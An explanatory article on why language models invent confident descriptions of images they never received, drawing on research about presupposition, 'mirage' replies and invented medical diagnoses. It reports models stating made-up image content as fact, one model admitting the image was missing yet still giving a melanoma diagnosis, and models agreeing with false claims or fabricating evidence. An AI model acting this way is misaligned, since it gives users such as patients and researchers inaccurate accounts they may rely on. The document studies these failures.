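# How language models invent descriptions of images they cannot see when given only an obscure caption

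## What a model has to go on when it gets a caption without the image

A language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. When people paste reports, papers or web pages into one, the images often get lost but the captions remain. When someone asks about a missing image, the model often describes it anyway, in the same tone it would use for an image it had received.

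A caption-only prompt is a prompt that contains the caption of an image but not the image itself. The following example is made up, and so are the farm and the kiln:

> Fig. 3. Lime kiln at Skarrow Farm, seen from the north-east, after the 1911 repairs.

Suppose someone gives a model this line and asks what the figure shows. A plausible reply, also made up, would be:

> The photograph shows a stone lime kiln from the north-east. Workers drew out the burnt lime through an arched opening at its base. The masonry around the arch is paler than the rest because of the recent repairs. Two workmen stand beside the kiln, one holding a shovel.

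### Three kinds of statement

The reply reads as a single description, but its statements have very different support.

| Statement in the reply | What supports it |
|---|---|
| There is a lime kiln, seen from the north-east, after repairs in 1911 | The caption entails it: if the caption is true, so is this |
| The kiln has an arched opening at its base | General knowledge about lime kilns |
| The kiln is of stone | General knowledge, though weaker, since builders also used brick |
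| The masonry around the arch is paler | Nothing: a picture-only detail |
| Two workmen stand beside it, one with a shovel | Nothing: a picture-only detail |
| The figure is a photograph | Nothing: it could be a drawing |

A picture-only detail is one that only the image can settle, not the caption or general knowledge. The last row is easy to miss, but nothing in the caption rules out the image being an engraving or a surveyor's sketch.

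The arch is a better guess than the workmen. Historic England's *Lime kiln and associated lime shed*, an entry in the English register of protected sites, describes a real kiln of this sort near Scales Green Farm in north-west England. Workers tipped limestone in at the top, burned it, and shovelled the quicklime out of a hole at the bottom, which they reached through an arch about two metres wide and three high. A model whose training text included accounts like this has good reason to expect an arch at Skarrow Farm, but less reason to assume that Fig. 3 shows it. At Scales Green, a lime shed stands against the front of the kiln to shelter the arch, so a photograph might show the shed but not the arch. At Skarrow, an arch on the south-west side of the kiln would be out of sight from the north-east.

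People can sort statements in much the same way from a caption alone. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid about 2,500 online workers to read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", where the stick is a picture-only detail, as possibly true. The workers could use what they knew about the world as well as the caption, so "definitely true" covers both entailed statements and the safest general knowledge. When other workers relabelled some 57,000 of the resulting pairs, they agreed least on the "might be true" class, so the boundary of the picture-only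 kind is not entirely clear even to people.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b the same instructions as the human workers, including the warning that there would be no photo. When asked for a caption that might be true, the models added feelings, intentions and relationships, such as people "enjoying" something or being "friends" or a "team". Some invention was expected here, since the instructions asked only for something possible. But the models also went beyond the original caption fairly often when asked for one that was definitely true. The two researchers checked a sample of 100 of these from each model and agreed that the new caption followed from the original in 84% of cases for GPT-4, 73% for Llama-2 and 70% for Mistral, compared with 87% for captions written by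 humans.

### What reaches the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language, sets out the procedure. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the text so far)

The model computes a probability distribution over the next token, picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. It writes a description of Fig. 3 this way, without checking whether there is a picture. After "Two workmen stand beside the", "kiln" is likely because of the words before it.

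A text-only model has no means of taking in images. A multimodal model can take in images as well as text, whether or not a user has supplied one. In the common design that Vo describes, a visual encoder first cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Further processing lets each list reflect the squares around it. The results are visual tokens, and they serve the language model as extra input:

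P(next token | the visual tokens, all the text so far)

If Fig. 3 were present and showed an empty yard, the visual tokens ought to make "workmen" less likely. Without the figure, both kinds of model have only the caption, the user's request and their training to work from.

A vision-language model and a text-only model can also share many of the same weights. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, describe how Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision by training a vision adapter for Llama 3.1, a text-only model, while leaving the text model's weights unchanged. When such a system writes about a figure it never received, its text comes from a network that was once a text-only model.

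Multimodal models are trained differently, though. Developers train them on pictures paired with questions or descriptions, and reward correct responses about the picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that the standard training data contain no examples in which the image is absent or belongs to a different question. Training therefore doesn't establish what the model should do in those cases. They hypothesize that the model answers as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question. A text-only model hasn't been trained this way to answer questions about pictures. Its training text presumably included many captions and descriptions, which may be enough to produce the Skarrow Farm reply, but because the cause is different, there is no reason to expect the same rate of invention.

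One experiment suggests that removing the image affects a multimodal model in ways that the lost information doesn't fully explain. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open multimodal model, on questions about pictures. When the researchers replaced each picture with a detailed written description, the model became severely over-confident. They then used an image generator to draw a new picture from the same description and gave that to the model. This brought its confidence partly back into line with its accuracy, although the new picture could add no evidence about the original. Captions contain much less detail than those descriptions, so applying this result to captions is an inference, but it is a reason not to treat a multimodal model without its image as simply a text-only model.

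### Confabulation, hallucination and mirage

Confabulation is stating invented detail as fact. The two workmen in the reply are a confabulation. They would have been a guess if the reply had presented them only as something a picture of this sort might show.

Confabulation is a term from clinical neurology and psychiatry for false accounts that patients give, often after brain damage, with no intention to deceive. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) repeats an old gloss on it, "honest lying". Clinicians call it provoked confabulation when a question prompts the false account. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports deliberately provoking it in people by asking them things they did not know and collecting the answers they gave anyway. One person, asked about a database command that groups rows, explained it as a way of splitting work between processors.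 The answer was wrong, but it had the same parts as a correct one: the command's name, an account of how it worked and its purpose. The Skarrow Farm reply is likewise laid out just as a real description would be.

"Hallucination" is the more common term and is used more loosely, for more or less any output that is false or that its source does not support. According to Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, researchers first used it for text unfaithful to a given source document, then for factual error in general, then for breaches of instructions or logic. Only 35% of the recent papers they audited reserved it for confident or plausible error. The word also suggests faulty perception, which is an odd thing to attribute to a program that has received only text. *Confabulation* (2024) gives this as one reason some writers now prefer the clinical term "confabulation".

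Kim and colleagues use a narrower definition of confabulation than the one above. They require the answer to be incorrect, and to stay incorrect with no admission of doubt, however the question is reworded. This works for questions with a known answer but poorly for Fig. 3. Nobody could tell whether the two workmen were a confabulation without seeing the picture, and if it happened to show workmen, the model's invention would no longer count as one.

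Neither word specifies whether there was an image in the first place. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a description of an image that was never supplied, given without any sign of doubt. The paper contrasts this with hallucination, which it uses to mean filling in unsupported detail "within a valid epistemic frame", or a situation the model has got right. If a model receives the real Fig. 3 and reports a shovel that is not in it, the reply is about a real picture and has one detail wrong. If the model receives no picture and reports the same shovel, it has the whole situation wrong, because it presents its reply as a report on something it has seen. The paper calls this a false epistemic frame.

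The tests gave multimodal models a question about an image but no image. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described anatomical features that fit its answer. Replies like these made up over 60% of responses on average across the models tested.

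Models can act as though missing text is present, just as they can with a missing image. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* reports that language models told to use a nonexistent section of the prompt tried to produce results as though it existed. This mistake is therefore not limited to models trained on images.

A caption complicates the definition slightly. If Fig. 3 were real, it would be in some book or archive, so a reply would be right to assume it exists. The mistake is to write as though the figure had come with the prompt. A reply that began "I can't see the figure, but pictures of lime kilns often show" could mention the same arch, workmen and shovel without being a mirage.

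### Why falsehood is not the test

A model that invents two workmen when describing a photograph of a kiln will sometimes be right, because people did photograph kilns with the men who worked them. We therefore can't call the workmen a confabulation on the grounds that they are not in the picture, since they might be.

Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, measured how often guesses about an unseen photo are true, though the guesses came from people rather than models. They took sentences that Bowman and colleagues' workers had written as things that might be true of a photo they couldn't see, and had new workers compare them with the photos. About 17% were true, 21% were false, and the remaining 62% or so could not be settled even with the photo in view. For example, one sentence said a man was cooking dumplings, but the photo didn't show clearly what he was cooking. Of the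 sentences the photo did settle, a little under half were true. The labels are somewhat noisy (the researchers disputed 12% of a sample of the corrected ones), and the photos showed everyday scenes, which are easy to guess. Still, a large share of invented details would survive a check against the picture, either because they are true or because the picture doesn't settle the matter.

Another reason models often answer questions about withheld images correctly is that the wording of the question can give the answer away. Ahmed and colleagues gave five multimodal models questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays and scanned documents, without the images. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Luck probably doesn't explain all of those answers.

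A grounded answer depends on the image and would change if the image were different. If a model has received Fig. 3 and someone replaces it with a picture with nobody beside the kiln, a grounded description will no longer mention the workmen. If the model never received the figure, its description cannot depend on which picture was used, even if every statement in it is true. Researchers test for grounding by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does.

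### How much of the evidence concerns captions

Little research tests this situation directly. Proebsting and Poliak's experiment gave models only captions, but it told them that there was no photo and asked for short alternative captions, one of them deliberately speculative, rather than a description of the picture. Two other studies come close. The LLaVA experiment replaced images with written descriptions, but then asked questions about them. Pitta and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 Vision a caption-like sentence with an all-black image, told it that an image was attached, and asked whether the image supported the sentence. They found a strong tendency to "hallucinate and imagine content".

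Most of the evidence comes from multimodal models asked about images that researchers had removed, blanked or swapped. These conditions differ because a model can detect and report a black rectangle, whereas a removed image leaves only the text. Models also vary widely in how they respond. When Hong and Quan (2026) blanked the images for nine open-weight multimodal models in *To See or To Please*, the Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%.

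The captions in these studies are also a poor match for the Skarrow Farm case. Bowman and colleagues took theirs from a collection of literal descriptions of ordinary photos, written by hired writers. They preferred these to the captions people give their own pictures, such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". A literal caption already identifies who is in the picture and what they are doing. "Lime kiln at Skarrow Farm" gives only a type of object and a name that means almost nothing to the model, so nearly everything visible is left unspecified. That probably gives a model more room to invent, but it could also make the missing information easier to notice. Experiments on ordinary captions cannot show which effect is stronger.

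## How a caption is turned into a description of a scene

The Skarrow Farm caption leads to a description of two workmen and a shovel in roughly three steps. First, the caption and the user's request imply that there is a picture. The model then accepts this, and finally writes what usually accompanies such a caption. Researchers have studied these steps separately and mostly with other kinds of prompt, so applying their results to captions is an inference at every step.

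### Taking the picture for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) defines a presupposition as information that a speaker marks as taken for granted rather than as the main point. Particular words and constructions trigger presuppositions. "After the 1911 repairs" presupposes that someone repaired the kiln in 1911, and the name "Skarrow Farm" presupposes that there is such a farm. If the user adds "What does the figure show?", the words "the figure" presuppose a figure that the reader can identify.

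Turning a statement into a question or a denial usually keeps its presuppositions. "Are there workmen in the figure?" and "There are no workmen in the figure" both assume that there is a figure, so answering the question with a plain yes or no doesn't challenge that assumption. To reject it, a model has to reply that no figure came with the prompt.

People often accept a presupposition they hadn't already known to be true, which linguists call accommodation. Someone who hears "I met Fred's sister" accepts that Fred has a sister. This works best when the new information is unremarkable. A hearer who doesn't know whether a speaker has pets will accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" more readily than the same sentence about a penguin. A figure that goes with a caption is similarly unremarkable. Context also helps. Without it, a hearer can't tell who is meant in "Fred is looking for the person".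 "Describe the figure" has the same problem on its own, but the caption mentions a kiln, a farm and a date.

The pet example comes from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, in which Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether language models accommodate too. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely took for granted that a party leader had done something at a rival party's conference, and put each question to three models three times. GPT-4o accepted the false information in 10% of replies, Llama-3-8B in 50% and Mistral-7B in 92%. GPT-4o accepted it 18% of the time when the invented event was likely at a conference, such as a speech, but 2% of the time when it was unlikely, such as karaoke.

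GPT-4o could reject the false speeches because of what it had learned about German politics, but knowing about lime kilns doesn't help a model tell whether Fig. 3 came with the prompt. The only evidence for that is in the input. A text-only model could in principle always reject the presupposition that a figure is attached, since it can never receive one.

The form of the request also matters. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into prompts of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims on average across the five strengths, and 37–70% at the strongest. The researchers suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants.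 They also read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim, and found that about 12% fabricated evidence outright, nearly all in response to requests for a report or article. "Describe Fig. 3" is also a request for text that only makes sense if the presupposition holds, so it is probably closer to those requests than to a neutral question.

### When the user wants an imagined scene

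Accepting the presupposition is sometimes appropriate. A novelist might paste in the Skarrow Farm caption and ask for a description of the photograph, knowing that there isn't one. The novelist wants the model to invent the workmen, so "I can't see a figure" would be unhelpful.

If the user is instead a historian whose copy of a report has lost its figures, the same reply is a confabulation, because the historian will take the workmen as fact and nothing in the reply signals that they are invented. The two cases differ in the understanding between user and model, which the prompt often leaves unclear. "Write a description to go with this caption" suggests invention, "What does Fig. 3 show?" suggests a report, and a caption with no request could mean either. When the request is unclear, an unneeded caveat does less harm than a missing one. A novelist who gets "No figure came through, but such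 a photograph might look like this" has one extra sentence to read, while a historian who gets no such caveat may cite workmen who never existed.

Linguists have described a similar choice in how people accommodate. "Maybe Wilma thinks that her husband is having an affair" could mean that perhaps Wilma is married and suspects her husband. Most hearers instead conclude that Wilma is married, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody really knows why. Similarly, a mirage treats the figure as part of the actual conversation, whereas an openly imagined description only supposes that there is one.

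### The formula for a missing image

Once the model has treated the figure as real, it has to generate the contents. It writes one token at a time, so its first choices constrain the later ones. After "The photograph shows", for example, it is unlikely to mention a surveyor's pencil lines. Sathyanathan and colleagues saw a comparable effect in reasoning about false claims. Small early errors carried through the later steps and led to a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion, and the models seemed unlikely to retract an unsupported fact once they had introduced it.

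Ahmed and colleagues put the idea that a model fills in a likely image into a formula, their Proposition 2:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

- a is an answer, and q is the question. For a caption-only prompt, q is the caption together with the user's request.
- v is one possible image.
- p(a | q, v) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q when it receives image v.
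- p̂(v | q) is how likely the model's training makes image v, given the question. The hat marks it as a learned estimate, which may be wrong.
- ∫ … dv means adding up over all possible images, each weighted by p̂(v | q).
- v* is the single most likely image, the one with the highest p̂(v | q).

Suppose only three pictures are possible for the Skarrow Farm caption, and let a be "the reply mentions workmen". The numbers are made up.

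| Imagined picture v | p̂(v \| q) | p(a \| q, v) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the kiln with workmen | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Photograph of the kiln with nobody there | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Surveyor's drawing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.57 |

The 0.1 in the second row allows for the model sometimes reporting people who are not in a picture it has received. According to the formula, 57% of replies written without an image would mention workmen. The figure for the most likely picture alone is 90%, so the approximation on the right of the formula is poor here. The approximation works only when one picture is much more likely than the others. If the three pictures had probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the total would be 86.7%, close to 90%.

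If a stands for a whole reply, a model that follows the formula writes as if it had drawn one picture at random from p̂(v | q) and described it as though it were there. Each reply would therefore be specific and consistent with itself, even though the formula averages probabilities. A second reply to the same prompt might describe quite a different scene.

Ahmed and colleagues prove only that training doesn't determine what a model does when the image is missing. A model that declined every time the image was missing would have exactly the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The averaging is an assumption, which they introduce with the word "suppose". The formula also can't apply literally to a text-only model, for which p(a | q, v) has no meaning. To apply it, one would have to let v stand for the scenes that the model's training text describes.

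Even a multimodal model can follow the formula without anything like a picture inside it. *Mirage Probes* proposes two mechanisms. In one, the model builds false visual content internally and answers from it. In the other, it answers directly from the wording. The researchers examined the internal activity of two open multimodal models as they answered questions with the image present. Some questions got nearly the same reply when the image was removed. Others were reworded versions of those questions, which the model admitted it couldn't answer without the image. The best classifier could tell the two kinds apart 96–97% of the time on short radiology questions and 71–76% of the time on exam-style medical questions. The short questions offer few clues in their wording, so the researchers hypothesize that the models answer them from false visual content, but they leave the causal test to later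 work.

### Two hundred diagnoses for each missing image

If the formula is roughly right, asking the same question many times should produce a spread of specific answers, weighted towards the pictures the model rates as likely. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro about five kinds of medical image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a photograph of a skin mole. They sent the prompt for each kind 200 times, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in generating the text.

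The prompt never had an image attached, but it began "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the note that some software adds when an image is attached. It then told the model to describe "this imaging of my chest X ray", or another type of image, and to give a final diagnosis. The false count is a presence cue (wording that implies an image is attached), and such cues make models invent descriptions more often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models invent than of how often they do it.

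The answers covered a range of diagnoses for each kind of image. "Normal" was among the most common results, as was a category for replies without a diagnosis, which included those that pointed out the missing image, those that refused on safety grounds and empty ones. Taken together, though, illnesses were considerably more common, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

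This spread fits the averaging half of the formula better than it fits the approximation, which would give much the same answer every time. Another experiment seems closer to the approximation. In it, *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* masked the relevant part of 200 skin images.

The medical model in that 2026 paper failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to one diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. But it did receive an image, with only the lesion hidden. Repeating one diagnosis also doesn't require an imagined picture, since the model could just be giving the answer it had learned to give most often.

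### Why the invented diagnoses were serious

Ahmed and colleagues explain the skew by how images get into training data. People tend to publish an image because it shows something noteworthy, so p̂(v | q) leans towards noteworthy images. A scan with a tumour, for example, is more likely to appear in a journal than a clear one. The same reasoning would apply to Skarrow Farm. Whoever chose a photograph to illustrate the 1911 repairs probably chose one that showed them, which would make the paler masonry a natural detail for a model to invent.

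Asadi and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this explanation, and others are possible. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose. Text about moles often discusses melanoma, whether or not it comes with a picture. Developers may also have trained the model to be cautious about health, which would make it risk a false alarm rather than miss a cancer.

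Some other replies in the study suggest that the wording of the request plays a part. Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke when asked to check an MRI for "signs of acute infarction". But GPT-5 wrote a full report describing a normal chest X-ray when asked whether it had any abnormal findings. So neither the wording nor the choice of published images leads a model to describe an illness every time.

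*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) reused the prompt with newer models and added a sentence giving the patient's age, sex and race. If models fill in a likely image for the question, changing these details should change the diagnosis, and for GPT-5.4 it did. When asked about a brain MRI of a 32-year-old white woman, it named multiple sclerosis in 72 of 100 replies. For a 65-year-old white woman, its most common answer was meningioma, a usually benign tumour, which it named in 58 of 100.

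The skin results don't fit well with the idea that noteworthy images explain everything. GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for every 32-year-old was an ordinary benign mole. For 65-year-olds it was melanoma if they were white, and otherwise a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. Melanoma really is more common in older white people. As Vohra points out, biased training data and accurate knowledge of disease rates would produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

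Claude Opus 4.7 fits the formula less well. With no description of the patient, it abstained every time. In prompts where a 65-year-old white man was asking about a "skin mole", it named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies, but when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it abstained in all 100. Pictures of moles and skin lesions look alike, so p̂(v | q) should barely have changed. After the same change, GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis stayed the same, at 65% compared with 62%. The formula may describe what a model invents when it answers, but it doesn't predict whether the model will answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the model in the 200-seed experiment, abstained almost every time, but Vohra also required a fixed reply format, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

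A model can also reject a presupposition and still act on it in the same reply. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field, which the format allowed it to leave empty.

### Different answers to the same question

Asadi and colleagues also collected replies to questions about missing images that did not include the false attachment count. In several cases, including the kidney and heart muscle answers, models gave incompatible answers to the same question, each with its own supporting detail.

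| Question about a missing image | Answer | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which celestial object is this? | Saturn (GPT-4.1) | Prominent rings |
| | Mars (Gemini-3-Pro) | Reddish colour, white polar cap |
| | The Moon (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Dark plains, cratered highlands |
| Which tissue is on the slide? | Kidney (GPT-5) | The kidney's filtering units and tubules |
| | Heart muscle (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Branching fibres, discs between cells |
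| What language is the newspaper in? | Spanish (Gemini-3-Pro) | The mastheads of two Spanish-language papers |
| | Chinese (Gemini-3-Pro, set to reason less) | Phrases in Chinese characters |

The evidence fits the answer in every row. We would expect this if each model described a single imagined picture, but also if it relied on text alone, since writing about Saturn usually mentions the rings. The three celestial objects are among the most photographed in the sky, so the models disagreed only within a small set of likely pictures.

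The researchers chose these single replies as illustrations, and most of the disagreements are between different models. They show that models differ in which details they treat as likely, but give little evidence of how much one model's replies vary. The newspaper example comes closest to showing that variation, because both answers came from the same model at different settings. Under the formula, repeated replies to the Skarrow Farm caption should mostly agree on the arch, which appears in many pictures of kilns, and differ on whether anyone is standing beside it.

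## What an unfamiliar name in the caption does

Whether a model answers a caption-only prompt at all may depend partly on the names in it. No model has learned anything about Skarrow Farm, and research suggests that a wholly unfamiliar name tends to make declining more likely in models that developers have trained to admit ignorance. A familiar name can lead these models to answer when they shouldn't. Nearly all of this research used plain questions about things like athletes, films and shops, so applying it to captions is an inference.

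### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name. When they had it continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The model had no information about a Michael Batkin, but text that starts this way nearly always goes on to name a sport. When they asked it the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. The difference comes from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant.

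The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as sport or a particular person. One group of features makes replies like the apology more likely. Any question from a user seems to activate this "can't answer" group, so the model declines unless something suppresses these features. Another group marks names as unfamiliar and makes the model more likely to decline. This group also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

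When the question was about Michael Jordan instead, features tied to Jordan activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group of features, and the model answered "Basketball". A known-entity signal is internal activity like this, which marks a name as familiar and makes the model more willing to answer.

To test this account, the researchers altered the model's internal activity. When they strengthened the known-entity features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the known-answer features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the model's normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had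 found only part of the mechanism.

The signal can also misfire because it responds to the name, even when the model doesn't know the particular fact the user wants. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The familiarity of Karpathy's name therefore seems to have prevented the model from declining.

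### The same signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Each pattern got a score:

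s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

They scored patterns for unknown names in the opposite way. The best patterns worked for all four types of name and appeared in the middle layers of the network. In the smaller Gemma model, the pattern for known names was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the pattern for unknown names was active on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

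The researchers also steered the models, which means adding a pattern to the activity while the model is running:

x_new = x + α·d

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at a given token, d is the pattern and α sets how much of it to add. The researchers tested this on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name pattern made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Adding the known-name pattern made it decline only slightly less often than usual, but removing the unknown-name pattern entirely made it decline far less often. In one case, the model declined a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-name pattern. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

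Steering by adding the unknown-name pattern also made the later layers draw less on the name, even if the name was well known, while adding the known-name pattern made them draw more on it.

Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in the base model, the version before fine-tuning, and the same patterns affected whether the fine-tuned model declined to answer. Fine-tuning probably used a signal the base model already had. So a base model might have the signal and still write "Pickleball", because it has not been trained to decline.

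A newer paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), found stronger effects by steering the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B on questions about athletes. The model declined every question about well-known athletes when steered towards "unfamiliar", and none about obscure or invented ones when steered towards "familiar". Without steering, however, the strength of the signal didn't predict which obscure or invented names the model would decline. A separate pattern in the late layers also controlled whether the model declined, without changing the familiarity signal. The name is evidently only one factor in whether this model answers.

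The signal might only reflect that invented names are unusual strings of letters. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this in Bielik, a Polish language model, using AUROC, the probability of correctly picking the well-known name from a pair, where 0.5 is guessing. The number of tokens in the name alone separated well-known athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. But the model's internal activity separated well-known names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, even though all of these names were real. Most of the signal therefore does seem to reflect familiarity.

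A model can also respond to an unfamiliar name by becoming vaguer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models of very different sizes. Simple classifiers were best at telling real names from made-up ones when they used the activity just before the middle layers. The paper also trained classifiers to predict whether the model was about to give a specific name or fall back on a general category. For Fig. 3, falling back would mean writing "an old industrial structure" rather than inventing two workmen.

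The signal does not show whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concluded that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is correct. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate pattern associated with wrong answers in a small Gemma model, but its AUROC was only 0.73.

### Facts that appear only once in training

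The known-entity signal helps explain why a model answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the answer is so often wrong when the fact is rare. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

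A birthday is an arbitrary fact because nobody can work it out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that follow from rules. A model can learn to add from examples, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays.

The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of someone's bird sightings in a wood are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a species they haven't seen before is about a fifth. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model can only guess those, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

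Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, their Theorem 2. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know".
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays it is 364.
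- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely with how often those responses occur in the training distribution. If the two match, δ is zero.

With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0050, so the model must get at least 18.9% of its responses wrong. This bound is provably close to the highest possible, since a calibrated method exists that would get at most about 20.0% wrong in this example. With only a million examples, the third term rises to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to 7.7%.

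The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that later questions come from the same mix as the training questions. It also assumes that each question has a single correct answer, equally likely to be any of the possible ones and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" never counts as an error, so a model that always gave that reply would make no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model would be badly calibrated. If the training text usually gives a date, a calibrated model has to give one about as often.

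The bound therefore mainly applies to base models, which tend to be well calibrated. Fine-tuning can make a model less calibrated and more willing to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination isn't inevitable in such models. They think it persists largely because most tests give points for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

Details that appear only in the picture fit the theorem's assumptions only partly. Whether workmen are standing beside a kiln isn't completely arbitrary, since photographs of kilns have things in common and a model can guess better than chance. How many workmen there are, where they stand and what they are holding are closer to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If nobody described Fig. 3 in writing, those details never appear in the training text. The reasoning behind the theorem suggests that a calibrated base model would often get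 them wrong, but the theorem doesn't give an error rate for them.

Asking a different model is unlikely to help. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models in Arabic and English and found that facts missing from one model are mostly missing from models of other families too. When one model's list of unknown items was used to predict another's, 76% to 99% of the predictions were right, depending on the pair. The facts that models did have overlapped much less. If two models agree about the workmen at Skarrow Farm, they may just have learned the same things about kilns, and they probably aren't drawing on a shared record of the picture.

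### Tests with non-existent names and rare facts

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tested how 13 models respond to requests about things that don't exist. They mixed words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. They also had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, and searched the web to check that none existed. The prompts were ordinary requests for information, for example about "a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse". Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

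*HalluLens* separately asked the same models about facts from Wikipedia, which had probably been in their training text. The last column shows how often the models declined those questions.

| Model | Treated mixed names as real | Treated made-up businesses, events and brands as real | Declined questions about Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
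| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

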